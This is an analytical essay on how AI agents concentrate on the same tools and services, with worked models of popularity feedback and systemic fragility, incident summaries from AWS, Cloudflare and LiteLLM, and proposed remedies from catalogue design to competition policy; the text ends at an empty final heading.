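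A citation by an AI search engine may not make a website visibly more popular. *Answer Bubbles* cites a Pew Research study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Unless an engine tracks its own citations, most of them will barely affect the traffic figures that other rankings might use.

### Do catalogues rank by those counts?

The evidence that agents can see popularity counts is clearer than the evidence that catalogues rank by them. Smithery, for example, shows connection totals but did not sort the first page of its catalogue by them.

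Academic search is a better-established case. According to *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023), Google Scholar gives priority to highly cited articles. An agent that uses it to find references would see those articles first, and if its user published a paper citing them, their citation counts would rise. This could create a feedback loop even if the model itself had no preference for famous papers. The loop's strength is hard to estimate because the number of published references that now come from agents is unknown.

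### Does agents' output enter later training?

AI-written code is now common where people publish software. AISI found signs of AI assistance in 6% of MCP servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. Its method looks for labels that coding agents leave behind, so it misses unlabelled help. Developers who train models on recent public code will probably include some of this material, but these figures don't show which files any developer used.

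People may also be writing less of the material that models once learned about new tools from. Malo and colleagues found that the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow received only 986 new questions in September 2026, about 99% fewer per month than in 2022, though the decline had begun years before ChatGPT. The training data may include thousands of human answers about a library that became popular before 2022, but for a newer library, models have to rely more on its documentation and on examples written by agents.

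Popular frameworks have an advantage when an agent works from memory. Huang and colleagues asked coding agents to build programs with each of 51 frameworks, without giving them documentation or source code. A third of the attempts passed the tests and made proper use of the framework. The frameworks that still worked had a median download rank of 22nd, compared with 34th for those that failed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training data containing more examples of popular frameworks. When the agents could read the source code, the success rate rose to 40%, so a good search tool could make up for part of a newcomer's disadvantage.

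The researchers assigned the frameworks, so their experiment shows that agents work better with popular options but not that agents choose them more often. In Blankenstein and colleagues' training experiment, repeated exposure made a small model pick a service more often, which is some evidence for the second step. Nobody seems to have traced the whole loop, from one model's choices through public code to its successor's choices.

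AI-written text can also feed back into AI systems without any training, through the pages they cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, a detection program classified about 16% of the readable cited pages as AI-generated. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed almost a third of the articles in a test on sites known for AI-written content. Only 2.9% of these AI-generated pages came from the 25 most-cited domains, so this feedback seems so far to bring in many obscure sites instead of strengthening the most-cited ones.

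*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* tested what happens when models' own papers join the pool they cite from, adding 120 new ones in each of eleven further rounds. The models' shared preference neither faded nor grew stronger, though fewer and fewer of the original papers benefited from it. In this setup, being cited did not make a paper more likely to be shown. The result suggests that AI-written papers don't amplify a preference just by being available, but the study did not test whether retraining the models would amplify it.

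### Why one set of counts is not enough

Very unequal counts can arise when nobody copies anyone. Suppose each MCP server has a fixed appeal that depends on many factors, such as how useful it is and how well known its maker is. If these factors multiply, appeal will roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. The share of choices that goes to the top fraction $p$ of servers is then

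$$S(p) = \Phi(\sigma - z_p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point, and $z_p$ is the point that a fraction $p$ of the curve lies beyond. With σ = 2.47, the top tenth of servers gets 88.3% of choices, the same as in Rosenblat and colleagues' data. The top ten of 2,874 servers then get about 41%, close to the actual 45.7%.

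Fixed differences in appeal could therefore explain nearly all of the measured skew, but they would have to be very large. A server one standard deviation above another would need about 12 times its appeal. Cumulative advantage can also produce a lognormal distribution among servers of the same age, if each server's count grows every month by a random percentage of its current size.

Differences in the tools' ages make the counts harder to interpret. By February 2026, more than 97% of the tools in AISI's survey had been available for roughly a year or less. An older tool may have a higher total only because it had longer to gain users.

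Requiring a minimum number of GitHub stars also reduces the Gini coefficient, because it removes many unpopular projects from the sample. AISI took servers from GitHub only if they had at least one star, and Huang and colleagues' GitHub search required at least 1,000.

### What data over time would show

The most direct check is whether tools with more past users gain more new ones, but it can mislead. In the following invented example, three tools differ in appeal, their appeal never changes, and nobody can see how popular each one is.

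| Tool | Installations in each of the first 12 months | Total after 12 months | Installations in month 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 100 | 1,200 | 100 |
| C | 10 | 120 | 10 |

Tool A has ten times as many total users as tool B and gains ten times as many new users. A researcher who compared growth with current size would estimate a feedback exponent of exactly 1, although there is no feedback.

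An accidental jump in download counts is more informative. Suppose a faulty build system downloads tool B 10,000 extra times. If installations return to 100 a month after the fault ends, fixed appeal is the better explanation, but if they stay higher, popularity probably brought in new users. Shen and Sood created such jumps on purpose and detected no response among human developers, though agents might respond differently.

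Researchers would also need to compare jumps in popularity of different sizes. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014), a review of cumulative advantage in many fields, describes a threshold in scientific citations, where only papers above it benefit from their popularity. A single exponent for all tools would hide a threshold like this, and a small artificial boost might not lift a tool above it.

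The survival of newcomers is a second source of evidence. Researchers could follow all the tools published in one month and see which still gain users a year later. If, among equally good tools, those that happened to get a few early users do much better, that points to cumulative advantage. Measuring quality separately from popularity is difficult, but one way is to run the tools on the same tasks. Newcomers backed by a large company start from a different position. For example, Google's and Amazon's agent frameworks were relatively new in April 2026 but already ranked eighth and ninth by downloads.

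Turnover among the most popular tools would show whether early leaders can lose their place. A stable top ten is weak evidence of feedback, because the best tools may remain the best. Frequent changes would be stronger evidence against lock-in. AISI found that tools for taking actions, such as controlling a browser, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Tools that only read or analyse information lost share despite their early popularity, though individual servers may still have kept their lead within each category.

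Researchers could already use AISI's monthly download records for 3,854 servers to measure growth, survival and turnover for individual servers. To find out whether agents drive any feedback, they would also need registries to record which installations came from agents and what popularity figures those agents had seen.

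## When shared dependence makes a system fragile

Heavy reliance on one tool does harm only when the tool fails. Concentration can increase systemic fragility, the chance that one failure disables or misleads a large part of a system at once, even if no tool fails more often than before.

### Ten tools or one

Suppose 1,000 agents can use any of ten equivalent tools, each of which fails independently on 1% of days. If 100 agents use each tool, one tool's failure stops 100 agents, but if they all use the same tool, its failure stops all 1,000. Either way, an average of ten agents are stopped per day.

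The difference is in the very bad days. With even use, half the agents stop only if at least five tools fail on the same day, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{10-k} \approx 2.4\times 10^{-8},$$

or about 2 in 100 million. If everyone uses one tool, the chance is 1 in 100. On the other hand, small disruptions are more common with even use. At least some agents stop on 9.6% of days, compared with 1% of days when they all share a tool.

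The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, determines how much the losses vary. If tool $i$ has a share $s_i$ of the agents and every tool fails with probability $p$, the variance of the share of agents out of action is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2.$$

The index is 0.1 with even use and 1 with a single tool, so the standard deviation of the daily loss is about 31 agents in the first case and 99 in the second. But the average loss is ten agents in both cases.

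A tool that everyone uses may also be better maintained. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of days instead of 1%. The average loss then falls from ten agents a day to one, but all 1,000 agents still stop together about once every three years. On any given day, this is about 40,000 times as likely as losing half the agents would be if they were spread across ten ordinary tools.

Which arrangement is better depends on how harm grows with the number of agents that stop at once. If harm grows in proportion to that number, the reliable hub causes a tenth as much as the other arrangement. If it grows with the square, the two are about equal, and if it grows with the cube, the hub causes about eight times as much. For personal email assistants, the growth is probably close to proportional, since a user whose assistant stops is hardly affected by whether others have stopped too. Harm grows faster when the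 agents are meant to cover for one another, as they might in a group of hospitals.

### Failures that agents notice

The calculation assumes that an agent can do nothing when its tool fails. Outages, however, are the easiest failures to recover from, because an agent that gets an error or no answer can notice the problem and try another tool within seconds.

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud company, cut off access to its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to two automated programs that updated the service's network addresses. One was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set, which left no addresses. New connections failed for almost three hours. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions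 could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

A silent error is harder for an agent to escape, because the tool still returns answers that look normal. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse without stopping it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a reduction in default reasoning, an instruction to write shorter answers, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug made Claude forgetful and led it to choose odd tools. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

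Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its standard evaluations initially reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a similar episode the year before, when bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers.

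Backup systems can also miss failures they weren't designed to detect. During the AWS outage, the company's support centre switched to another region as planned. It could also bypass the system that checked customers' accounts if that system didn't respond. But the system returned invalid data, so the support centre locked out legitimate customers.

One fault can cause both an outage and a silent error. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages and filters out unwanted automated traffic, sent an oversized configuration file to its machines. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the newer version of its software crashed and returned error pages, while the older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot-detection score of zero. Websites on the older version that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people,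 and those that didn't use it were unaffected.

Concentration makes silent errors harder to detect because agents have fewer independent answers to compare. If a group of agents uses three weather services, a faulty forecast from one will probably differ from the other two. If they all use the faulty service, they will agree and have no obvious reason to check. The agents may then repeat the error to others, and false claims that start with a central agent tend to spread further.

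### Compromised tools

A compromised tool is worse than one that is down or makes ordinary errors, because an attacker controls it and may want it to appear normal. The attacker can use it to steal data or mislead agents, and the number of victims grows with each new user.

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call language models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing code that ran when someone installed the package and stole passwords and access keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the attack came after an access token was exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised.

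*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's finding that the two versions were downloaded 46,996 times in the 46 minutes they were available. At that rate, there would have been about 1.5 million downloads in a full day. The figure counts downloads rather than people or agents, but it shows how quickly a popular package can spread malicious code.

The theft came to light quickly partly because of a bug in the attackers' code. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that the bug made the code start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it ran on. Without the bug, users might have kept installing the package for much longer. Switching to another package afterwards would not have protected the keys already stolen.

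### Losing a hub from a network

In the worked example, each agent relied on one tool. In a larger network, agents may also reach information or services through one another, so losing a hub can disconnect agents that never used it directly.

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) simulated the loss of nodes in two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was a hub-based network built by preferential attachment. The other linked random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had a similar number of links. The researchers removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

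| Nodes removed | Hub-based network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at random | paths stay the same length | paths get longer |
| The 5% with the most links | paths double in length | much the same as random removal |
| At random until the network falls apart | no clear breaking point | breaks up at about 28% |
| Most connected first until it falls apart | breaks up at about 18% | breaks up at about 28% |

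Hub-based networks survive random failures because most nodes have few links, so a failure usually hits one that hardly matters. The same unevenness makes losing a hub damaging. In an example with 130 nodes, the five most connected nodes had direct links to more than 60% of the hub-based network, compared with 27% of the random one.

Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of nodes at random had no effect on path lengths, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled them. The network broke up when about the most connected 3% of nodes were gone. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* describes similar results for food webs, which held together until about 95% of species were removed at random, but only until about 20% were removed when the most connected species went first.

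These results apply best to agents that pass information through a network. For example, if 200 agents form a perfect star, a random failure has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting the centre, but losing the centre disconnects all the others. In Papachristou and Yuan's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet built networks close to this shape when they chose whom to befriend.

When a tool fails, an agent that calls it directly loses it, however well connected the rest of the network is. Random failures rarely hit a leading hub in a network of 10,000 nodes, but in a market of ten equally reliable tools, one in ten hits the leading tool. Failures are also often not random, since attackers have more to gain from attacking popular tools and heavy traffic is more likely to overload them.

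### Hidden shared suppliers

Ten tools provide much less protection if they all depend on the same supplier. Suppose each tool in the worked example still fails on 1% of days, but all ten run on one cloud service that fails on 0.1% of days and takes them all down. The remaining failures are independent. The average loss is still ten agents a day, but the chance of losing at least half of them all at once rises from about 2 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000.

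In this example, only a tenth of each tool's failures come from the cloud service, but those failures remove nearly all the protection against a very bad day. Such a day is now as likely as if everyone used the single hub that was ten times more reliable, but without the hub's benefit of fewer failures. The tools' market shares would not reveal the risk, because each tool would still have exactly 10%.

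Rival AI services share suppliers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025), the Cloudflare fault took ChatGPT offline and reportedly caused problems for Claude. The article reports that Cloudflare serves about 20% of the world's websites. A user who tried Claude because ChatGPT was down might have hit the same fault.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

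Anthropic may have been one of those partners. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX rented a data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic attributed Claude's outage to an unspecified infrastructure problem, so the two services could have failed for the same reason. OpenAI blamed a routing error for the first of its two disruptions that day. No common cause had been publicly confirmed by the next day, and the overlap with ChatGPT may have been a coincidence.

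Software packages can hide shared dependence in the same way. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed. A developer, or an agent acting for one, could choose any of those packages without knowing that it would install LiteLLM.

Suppliers themselves can overlook such connections. Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, had a defect that made it look up certain user accounts through Northern Virginia, wherever the customer was. During the October outage, customers in every AWS region therefore could not run queries with those accounts for about an hour and a half.

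### When everyone switches at once

Even if agents notice an outage and have an independent alternative, the alternative needs room for them. Suppose a tool with a share $s$ of all use fails and its users move to the remaining tools. Those tools then need spare capacity equal to

$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

of their normal load. That is 11% if the failed tool had a tenth of all use, but 100% if it had half and 900% if it had nine tenths. The more concentrated a market is, the less likely its smaller tools are to have enough spare capacity to replace the leader.

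Tools can be overloaded even when the system has enough total capacity, if too many agents switch to the same one. Suppose ten tools serve 100 agents each and can handle 120. If one fails and its agents spread out evenly, each remaining tool serves about 111 agents and keeps working. If they all choose the same substitute, that tool has to serve 200. If it fails under the load, all 200 agents may switch to the same tool again and overload it too.

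This kind of cascade is more plausible when agents run on the same model, because they may well share a second choice as well as a first. They can avoid it if they receive the right information. In Ezaki and colleagues' freight simulation, agents moved elsewhere when they saw higher prices and full carriers, but they chose only once a day. Agents that switch within seconds may all have moved before any sign of congestion appears. Overload is mainly a risk for services that run on servers, not for installed packages.

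The AWS outage shows how a backlog can delay recovery long after engineers have repaired the original fault. When the database came back, the system that managed AWS's physical servers had to re-establish control of a very large number of them at once. This took so long that each attempt expired before it could finish and had to be queued again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had to limit new requests and restart machines to clear the queue.

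Further backlogs then delayed network connections for new virtual servers, and automatic checks classified healthy equipment as faulty. The system took that equipment out of service, which left some applications without enough capacity. The database fault lasted less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted more than fourteen.

Cloudflare had a similar but smaller problem. After engineers replaced the faulty file, a backlog of login attempts, along with retries from users who had failed to get in, overloaded its customer dashboard. The AWS backlog was mainly the company's own internal work, while Cloudflare's came from users trying to log in to the same service as before. Because neither overload came from users moving to a rival, both cases are only indirect evidence about what would happen if many agents chose the same substitute.

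Agents' speed could make such a surge harder to stop. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of fast, connected agents could crash suddenly, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, which researchers have linked to automated trading. Financial markets differ from tool catalogues in many ways, but agents in both can react to one another faster than people can intervene.

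### Do popular tools fail less?

The main argument for hubs is that they get more scrutiny and better maintenance. A company with many customers can afford more engineers, and its customers will report problems that nobody would find in an obscure tool. If this makes failures rare enough, agents may be safer relying on one very good service than spread across ten poor ones.

Some evidence supports this. Prince writes that Cloudflare had gone more than six years without another outage that stopped most of its core traffic. Such outages therefore occurred on fewer than one day in 2,000, a better record than that of the reliable hub in the worked example. AWS promises a public account of any failure with broad and significant effects on customers, and it published its account of the October failure after three days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. After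 that failure in one region, AWS also switched off the faulty address programs worldwide until it could fix them.

Popularity probably helped users of LiteLLM too. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. With fewer users, the crashes might have gone unexplained for longer. Users' reports also helped Anthropic find the problems with Claude Code that its own tests had missed.

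But popularity attracts attackers as well. Suppose the chance of a successful attack on a tool is proportional to its number of users, so that it equals $a s_i$ for some constant $a$. With $N$ agents in total, the expected number whose tool is compromised is

$$\sum_i (a s_i)(N s_i) = aN\sum_i s_i^2.$$

The average loss is now proportional to the Herfindahl index, so it is ten times as large when everyone uses one tool as when users are spread evenly over ten. Concentration therefore raises the average loss as well as making losses happen together. Better security can offset this, but a tool with ten times the users would have to cut an attacker's chance of success tenfold to keep the average loss the same.

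LiteLLM's later history suggests that this is difficult. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a new system for publishing releases, with isolated environments and stronger security checks. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October attackers compromised the release process again and published another version that stole passwords and keys. This second attack came after the kind of attention that is supposed to make hubs safe. Still, one package isn't enough to judge how well scrutiny works in general, and an unpopular package might never have recovered from the first attack.

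The scrutiny argument is therefore more convincing for outages at large companies than for attacks on popular packages. A cloud company's revenue grows with its use, but a free package can gain millions of downloads without gaining the money or staff to protect it. Maintenance may also lag if a tool becomes popular very quickly. Agents' shared preferences, or someone manipulating their choices, could lead many agents to rely on a small project before anyone has checked whether it is safe.

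## Ways to limit harmful concentration

Some remedies weaken the popularity loop and others make heavy reliance on one option less dangerous, but few do both. For example, hiding download counts doesn't change a preference that all the models already share, and keeping a backup tool doesn't help a good newcomer that nobody has tried.

### Hiding or delaying counts

The most direct way to break the loop is to stop showing agents how often others chose each option. In the Music Lab experiments, both people and language models spread their choices more evenly when they saw no counts. A catalogue that hides its counts also has to leave them out of its search ranking.

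Hiding counts also removes some evidence of quality. A catalogue could instead show the share of a tool's users who still call it after a month, which wouldn't rise just because more people had tried the tool.

A milder option is to delay showing the counts. Under the urn rule (α = 1), if the first 20 agents choose without seeing counts, the chance that one of two equal tools ends up with at least three quarters of all uses falls from 50% to about 8%. If the first 100 do, it falls below 0.1%, because chance differences between the tools have mostly averaged out before any agent can copy earlier choices. When α is above 1, one tool will still take over after the counts appear, though it is more likely to be one that agents prefer on their own. A delay at launch also doesn't help a tool that arrives years later and has to compete with one that has a million recorded uses.

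### Shuffling the list

Shuffling the options for every request removes the advantage of being listed first. This has almost no downside for a shortlist of five, but shuffling a catalogue of thousands would be a mistake because agents rely on the order of search results to find suitable tools.

Shuffling doesn't change a model's preferences for particular services, so how much it helps depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp chose mainly by position, so shuffling would spread its choices much more evenly. Qwen3 235B's choices would change much less.

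Making the model's output more random is another easy fix, but it helps only a little. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, its combined bias score fell only from 0.350 to 0.285, and the same services stayed in front with slightly smaller leads.

### Filtering, then drawing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues also tested a method that splits the choice into two steps. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first reads the request and the list of candidate tools and returns only those that can do the job. The method then picks one of these at random, with equal probability, and shows the agent only that tool.

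They tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the filter returned, 99.6% were suitable, and it found 88.6% of all the suitable ones. The researchers then measured GPT-4.1 mini's bias with and without the method, again as the distance from an even split.

| | Services | Positions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses | 0.338 | 0.422 | 0.380 |
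| Filter and random draw | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.094 |

Choosing at random would score about 0.04, so most of the bias disappeared. One weather service still got less than its share, perhaps because the model had trouble calling it correctly even when it was the only tool available.

The filter performed worst when only two tools were suitable. The published figures imply that it returned both in 54% of those requests and only one in the other 46%, which left no alternative to draw. If a filter tends to drop the same tool, it brings back the favouritism the draw was supposed to remove.

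Past use has no influence among the tools that pass the filter, so the feedback exponent is zero and a suitable newcomer gets an equal share from its first day. But a tool that can do a job may not do it well. If five suitable tools succeed on 99, 95, 95, 90 and 80% of requests, an even draw succeeds on 91.8%, about seven points less than the best tool. A developer with one of five suitable tools could also raise its share of the draws from 20% to 71% by listing nine more copies of its tool. Drawing a supplier first, and then one of its tools, would prevent this as long as the developer couldn't register under several names.

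### Reserving some choices for exploration

Picking each tool with equal probability loses a lot of accuracy once it is clear which tool is best. Exploration loses much less because it reserves only a small share of choices for testing the tools. Statisticians study the trade-off between testing options and using the one that seems best as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide pulls between slot machines with unknown payouts.

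Suppose tool A works 80% of the time and tool B works 90% of the time. A group of agents that doesn't know this tries each tool once, then always uses the one with the higher observed success rate. There is an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) that A succeeds on its first call and B fails. If that happens, the agents use the worse tool forever, because B's observed success rate stays at zero and A's can never fall that low.

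Now suppose the group makes 1,000 calls a day and reserves 5% of them for whichever tool has the worse record. B gets 50 calls on the first day. By evening, there is about a 96% chance that B's record is better than A's, in which case the agents switch to B. If B had worked only 70% of the time, the reserved calls would have caused about five extra failures a day.

The agents in this example need far less randomness than agents that steeply copy popular choices, because they follow results instead of counts. Exploration only has to supply information, without also having to offset the copying. The agents also have to share their results. If 1,000 agents each made one call a day and kept private records, each would need years to learn what the group learns in a day.

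Some tasks are too important for experiments. An operator wouldn't want to send customers' payments through a service to find out whether it loses money, but could use test transactions. Exploration also spreads reliance only briefly, because once the agents know that B is better, it gets 95% of their calls.

### Ranking by measured quality

A catalogue that knows how good its tools are can simply list the best ones first. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* analyses this policy in a market where customers try a product before deciding whether to buy it. The chance of trying product $i$ depends on the visibility $v_i$ of its position, its initial appeal $A_i$ and its past purchases $d_i$. Its quality $q_i$ is the chance that someone who tries it then buys it. The next purchase is product $i$ with probability

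$$P(i) = \frac{v_i\, q_i\,(A_i + d_i)}{\sum_j v_j\, q_j\,(A_j + d_j)}.$$

A product's past purchases grow like money in a savings account with interest rate $v_i q_i$, so the product with the highest rate eventually dwarfs the others, however few purchases it started with. When the site lists products by quality, the best product has both the highest $q$ and the most visible position, so it has the highest rate. The paper proves that its market share tends to 100% with probability 1, even if its initial appeal is the lowest.

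The ranking also makes this happen much sooner. If a tool is 10% better than its rival and the ranking also gives it twice the visibility, its lead doubles each time the rival's count grows by about 80%. Without the extra visibility, the rival's count would have to grow about a thousandfold for the lead to double. The paper's simulations had 50 songs and 20,000 visits, with 400 runs for each policy. With the quality ranking, the best song got the most downloads in every run and its total barely varied, whereas download totals varied enormously with a popularity ranking.

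Quality ranking therefore makes the market predictable by turning it into a monopoly. It stops the winner from being decided by luck, but it doesn't reduce shared dependence and probably increases it, since a market that would have been split by chance among three tools ends up relying on one. If two products have the same quality and visibility, their long-run shares are still as random as in the urn model.

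The theorem assumes that each product's quality is already known. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) simulates a site that has to estimate it. The site starts with ten trials of each song and updates its estimate each time someone plays the song. The estimates quickly became accurate. The site then used them, along with appeal and past downloads, to choose the order that would bring the most downloads, and this produced more downloads than a popularity ranking.

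Ten trials would not be enough to tell similar tools apart. If one tool succeeds on 95% of tasks and another on 90%, ten tests of each would rank the better one first only about 65% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. Ranking it first 95% of the time takes about 150 tests of each. The savings-account argument also applies to a tool that the catalogue has wrongly ranked first. Twice the visibility outweighs a five-point difference in quality, so the worse tool would take over unless the catalogue kept testing. Separate rankings for different kinds of task would reduce both problems a little, since a tool that leads for legal searches may not lead for medical ones.

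### Substitutes and limits on share

An operator can keep using the best tool and have a substitute ready in case that tool fails. If the main tool fails on 1% of days and the substitute takes over successfully 95% of the time, the agents have no working tool on one day in 2,000. If nobody has tested the substitute and it works only half the time, because a password has expired or a data format has changed, they have none on one day in 200. The simplest test is to send the substitute a small share of the real work every day. The substitute also needs different suppliers from the main tool and enough capacity to serve all the agents at once.

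A substitute tool helps with outages because agents notice them. To catch silent errors, the operator also has to compare the two tools' answers. Suppose the agents do 10,000 tasks a day and repeat 1% of them on the second tool. If a fault corrupts one answer in ten, the first disagreement will appear after about 1,000 tasks, or two and a half hours. Comparing answers works for tasks with one right answer, such as looking up map coordinates, but not for web searches, where two good tools can return different pages.

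Capping any one supplier's share limits the damage if that supplier fails. With a 40% cap, a single failure can stop at most 400 of 1,000 agents, but at least 600 agents have to use something other than the best tool. The cap also has to apply to the suppliers behind the tools, such as a shared cloud company, and operators often don't know who those are.

An operator can also limit the damage from a breach by keeping each agent on one assigned tool, so that a breach exposes only that tool's agents. If agents instead pick a tool at random for each task, each agent soon has an account with every tool, and a breach at any one of them can expose every agent. The random draw that Blankenstein and colleagues used spreads calls evenly, but it doesn't contain breaches.

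### Portable interfaces and open registries

Tools are easier to replace when they share an interface. MCP lets an application connect to a new server without custom code, although two email tools can still name their inputs differently. New America's *AI agents and memory* warns that a common standard also concentrates control over how agents connect. A flaw in the standard, or a change that suits one company, could affect every tool that uses it.

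In its July 2026 opinion *AI agents*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, recommends developing standards for shopping agents through an open process that no dominant company can control. It also urges companies to let users move their data from one agent to another, since an agent that has learned a user's history is hard to replace.

A common protocol is of little use if the services behind it refuse connections. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) want platforms such as Gmail, Slack and Facebook to guarantee read and write access to AI applications that a user has authorised. A rival agent could then see the user's messages and reply to them.

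Openness creates a privacy risk. Bologa (2026) notes in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* that an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply just to move a meeting, so each additional provider is another company with access to private information. But a rival may collect less data than the current provider. Bologa argues that regulators should test dominant companies' security objections rather than assume they are true or false.

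Open registries could keep any one company from deciding which agents and tools others can find. According to MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Project NANDA, an MIT research initiative, is working on registries and on ways for agents to identify and verify one another, aiming to keep the network open before a few companies control it.

The registries' effect on the popularity loop depends on what they share. If several marketplaces draw on the same list of tools but keep separate download counts, a lucky start in one doesn't carry over to the rest. If they all display the same totals, they become one large market in which every agent copies the same early choices. Sharing test results doesn't cause this copying, though good information can still produce a monopoly. An open registry also has to keep out malicious tools, which takes more work when there are fewer limits on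 who can publish.

### Competition policy

Most competition proposals address which assistant people use, and only indirectly which tools the assistant picks. The Autorité de la concurrence found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents. It considers the sector easier to enter than to grow in, since a newcomer can build on someone else's model but can't easily reach the users of a large company's phones, browsers and office software.

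Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, summarises *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The report argues that an agent handling most of a person's shopping, news and messages becomes a gatekeeper that could charge sellers high commissions or favour partners and advertisers. Colville thinks competition would restrain such behaviour, because users who could easily change agents would leave one that treated them badly. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that the first successful agents will mostly belong to platform companies and follow their business interests, and calls for agents that users control.

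An earlier report by Sally Hubbard, the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, has five recommendations for policymakers:

- Give agents that do the work of human agents the same legal duties of loyalty, such as those a lawyer owes a client.
- Protect individual users from surveillance as well as business customers are already protected.
- Require meaningful transparency and audits.
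- Promote competition and interoperability.
- Stop dominant companies from using their infrastructure and distribution channels to shut out rivals.

A duty of loyalty to users would make it harder for an agent to favour its maker's services or accept payment for recommendations, and audits could reveal whether download counts influence its choices. But perfectly loyal agents would still pick the best tool for their users, and if millions of them choose the same one, they will all depend on it.

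Competition between assistants would not necessarily diversify the tools they use, either. In Blankenstein and colleagues' tests, models from five companies tended to choose the same services. More competition should be most effective against concentration caused by owners' defaults, because these differ between companies.

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission decided that Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that its own services use. The deadline is July 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). The decision applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest online platforms. According to *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, the act also requires makers of dominant operating systems to let users uninstall an agent that isn't essential. They must offer a choice of agents only if their own counts legally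 as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. Britain's competition regulator has proposed adding AI assistants to the screens on which Android and Chrome users choose a search engine, and prompting users to choose again each year (Stan, *UK regulator toughens Google choice screen proposals as AI assistants rise*, 2026).

There is less agreement about new rules. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that laws designed without AI in mind could soon be out of date. The Open Markets Institute's European office wants the DMA updated for that reason. The Autorité de la concurrence would rather enforce existing law fully and try non-binding measures first. Most of the companies and groups it consulted agreed, partly because writing new rules takes too long in a field that changes this fast.

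None of these policies limits how many agents may rely on one tool or requires anyone to keep a working substitute. They could make such precautions easier, but operators would still have to choose to take them.

### When to leave the leader alone

When a tool is popular because it is better, most of these remedies make agents worse off. Spreading choices evenly sends work to tools that fail more often. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, weakening reliable hubs made correct answers less common.

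Splitting users among tools can reduce quality if the tools improve with use. A strict limit also weakens the incentive to improve, because a tool that has reached its 40% limit can't gain users by getting better, although its smaller rivals still can.

These arguments are strong against remedies that ignore quality, such as an even draw, but they don't apply to every remedy. A leader that deserves its place would still win if misleading counts were hidden or newcomers were tested. Agents would use a substitute only when the leader fails. Moving agents away from a better tool is justified only if harm grows faster than the number of agents that fail together, or if nobody would notice the failures in time.

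An operator can test whether the most popular agent or tool is the best by running it and two or three rivals on the same few hundred tasks with the usage counts hidden. If it clearly wins, the operator still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid relying on it too heavily.

### A choice for 1,000 agents

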